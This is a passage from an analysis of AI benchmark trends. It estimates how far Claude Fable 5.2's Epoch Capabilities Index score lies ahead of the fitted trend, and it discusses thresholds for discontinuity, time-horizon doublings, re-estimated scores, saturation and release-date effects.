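The 13 models' residuals from their fitted line have a standard deviation of 1.16 points, or one month of progress, so Fable 5.2's lead is a little over five standard deviations. Allowing for uncertainty about the line itself reduces the lead to 4.3 standard errors.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it as one of the top two models on the index, which puts its score somewhere between its predecessor's 169 and Fable 5.2's 174.

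| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 174 | 169 to 174 |
| Trend at release | 167.9 | 168.2 |
| Points above trend | 6.1 | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| Months ahead | 5.2 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Standard deviations of residuals | 5.3 | 0.7 to 5.0 |
| Standard errors of forecast | 4.3 | 0.6 to 4.1 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a different index, also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, with a score five points above GPT-6 Astra's. Converting those five points to months would require a separate trend for that index, because they are not ECI points.

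Other methods make Fable 5.2 look less unusual. AI Impacts' formula starts from the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, which was already ahead of the trend. Fable 5.2 scored five points higher, equal to about four months of progress, and came roughly two months later, so it was only about two months early.

A later start date has a similar effect. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at a rate of 18 points a year. Extending that line puts Fable 5.2 less than three months ahead of it. But starting there exaggerates the recent pace, because GPT-5 Pro was further below the long trend than any of the other 12 models.

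Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record is also much wider than you would expect from the residuals. On 9 November it runs from about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge. If the trend continues, a score that high should occur about one time in twenty. The interval is wide because the researchers refit the trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores, so it includes errors in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7, for example, has a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 165.

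The wide interval probably understates how unusual Fable 5.2 was, because some errors would stretch the whole upper end of the scale and shift the model's score and the trend together. The residuals probably overstate it, because a new top score relies on the few benchmarks that are still hard. Even so, the model was very likely ahead of the trend.

### Thresholds for a fast trend

Five months is far below AI Impacts' thresholds. At 14 points a year, even a moderate discontinuity of ten years would take a jump of about 140 points. Fable 5.2 scores only 120 points higher than the weakest model in Epoch AI's table, a small model from April 2023 that scores 54.

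The time horizon gives a more extreme result. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, it would double about 33 times in ten years, growing by a factor of about ten billion. A model ten years ahead would therefore have a time horizon of about 290 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work for one person. A large discontinuity, of 100 years, would need a factor of about 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

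This problem came up in 2020, in the online discussion of Nuño Sempere's list of technologies. One participant imagined a secret American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project that spent $1 trillion on one AI model, when the largest projects of the day cost about $100 million. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had found that computing power in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings, so the programme would have been just under four years ahead of the trend. The participant concluded that, under AI Impacts' method, the jump would not count as a large discontinuity and might not register at all.

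The figures in that example are out of date, and the result depended on the unusually fast growth at the time. If the prior rate had been a factor of 2.5 a year, the same 10,000-fold jump would have equaled ten years of progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that rate since 2024 for the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter, which is a different metric from the size of one training run. Another participant pointed out that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had also come from sudden investment. The first participant accepted this but wanted to keep such jumps separate from technical ones, because outsiders can judge whether anyone is likely to spend that much.

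A lower threshold could be set in months, in doublings or relative to the trend's noise. Setting it in months keeps the measure's original purpose, which was to show how far a plan had gone wrong. If someone needs six months to prepare for models of a certain ability, a five-month jump removes most of that time, however fast the trend. The threshold then depends on how quickly people can respond, rather than on a round number chosen for ships and bridges.

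Doublings describe the change in what a model can do. Three doublings take a time horizon from 27 hours to 216, or from under a week of work to more than five weeks. That is 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 21 months if it doubles every 7, but users get the same improvement either way. Doublings don't apply directly to the ECI, because a score of 174 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 87. When Epoch AI launched the index, however, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, Fable 5.2's 6.1 points equal about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at METR's pace, which is close to the five months calculated from the index itself.

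The best way to tell whether a jump happened is to compare it with the noise in the earlier records. With 13 earlier records, 95 per cent of forecast errors should fall within 2.2 standard errors. By November 2026 that limit was 3.1 points, so a model only about 2.6 months ahead of the trend would reach it. A jump of that size might be clear but too small to matter. For AI, reporting the jump in months with its standard error is more useful than applying any single cut-off. To compare AI with older technologies, researchers can also divide the jump by the length of the trend before it. Fable 5.2's five-month jump is about a quarter of the 21-month trend from o1-mini to Fable 5, whereas each of AI Impacts' ten large robust events equalled more years of progress than its trend had lasted.

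### Problems with the scores

A model's ECI score can change when a later model is tested, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend for September 2026. By November its score was 169, nearly three months ahead of the same trend. Claude Fable 5.1's score also rose, from 164 in Lee's analysis to 166 in October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

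Re-estimating scores can change which models hold records. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, two points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks before it. GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists it at 155, two points above Gemini 3 Pro.

The calculation for Fable 5.2 has this weakness, because its score comes from a statistical method that Epoch AI adopted in November and the trend comes from the previous one. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but one point equals almost a month of progress. The page for GPT-5.2 also lists 173 as the best score on the index. If Fable 5.2 is at 173 and the trend should be one point higher, the model's lead shrinks from five months to three and a half.

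**Saturation.** A benchmark barely distinguishes between models that answer almost everything correctly. On the benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4, a model at 168 should score 99.1 per cent and a model at 174 should score 99.8 per cent, so a lead of five months shows up as less than one percentage point. On the benchmark with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.08, the two models should score 86 and 91 per cent.

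Perfect scores are a bigger problem because the formula reaches 100 per cent only at infinite capability. Epoch AI therefore counts anything above 99.9 per cent as 99.9. On the steeper benchmark alone, that score implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a limit of 99.99 per cent would imply 44 points. The full calculation combines many benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, so the choice of limit must have a much smaller effect in practice. It still has some effect, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a week after the change of method.

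A single index also averages abilities that improve at different rates. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics, more than three months ahead of the general trend, and at 164 on software engineering, more than a month behind it. A high score also may not carry over to ordinary work. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and when Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

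The index dates each model by its release, which can be well after somebody first had the ability. A constant delay would shift the whole trend without changing any jump. But if a developer normally waits six months and then releases one model after a single month, that model will appear five months early without any unusual progress. Some models never enter the series. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5, which was released, passed some questions to an older, weaker model for safety reasons, about 8 per cent of them in one company's tests. If this lowered Fable 5's score, the next jump was measured from a record that was too low, so it looks too big.

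A mistake about one date can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's earlier table has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later table lists two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one released that September with a score of 132.7. With the earlier table, AI Impacts' formula puts o1-mini five months early instead of two years, because the previous record is higher and the prior rate is faster. The merged entry may also be one reason the earlier analysis placed the acceleration in April.

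A single record score cannot show whether AI capability has jumped once or begun to improve faster, a limit that applies to any test for a break in a trend. The reasoning models of 2024 brought both a jump and a faster pace. The same could be true of Fable 5.2, particularly if AI is now speeding up AI research. Bogaart and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that the score is "just one data point".

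The next few releases should help show whether this was a one-time jump or a faster pace. After a pure jump, new records would follow a line parallel to the old trend and about six points above it. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year, they would rise above that line by another 1.2 points each month, about the size of a typical residual. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first month or two, but after six months they would differ by seven points, more than the size of the jump.
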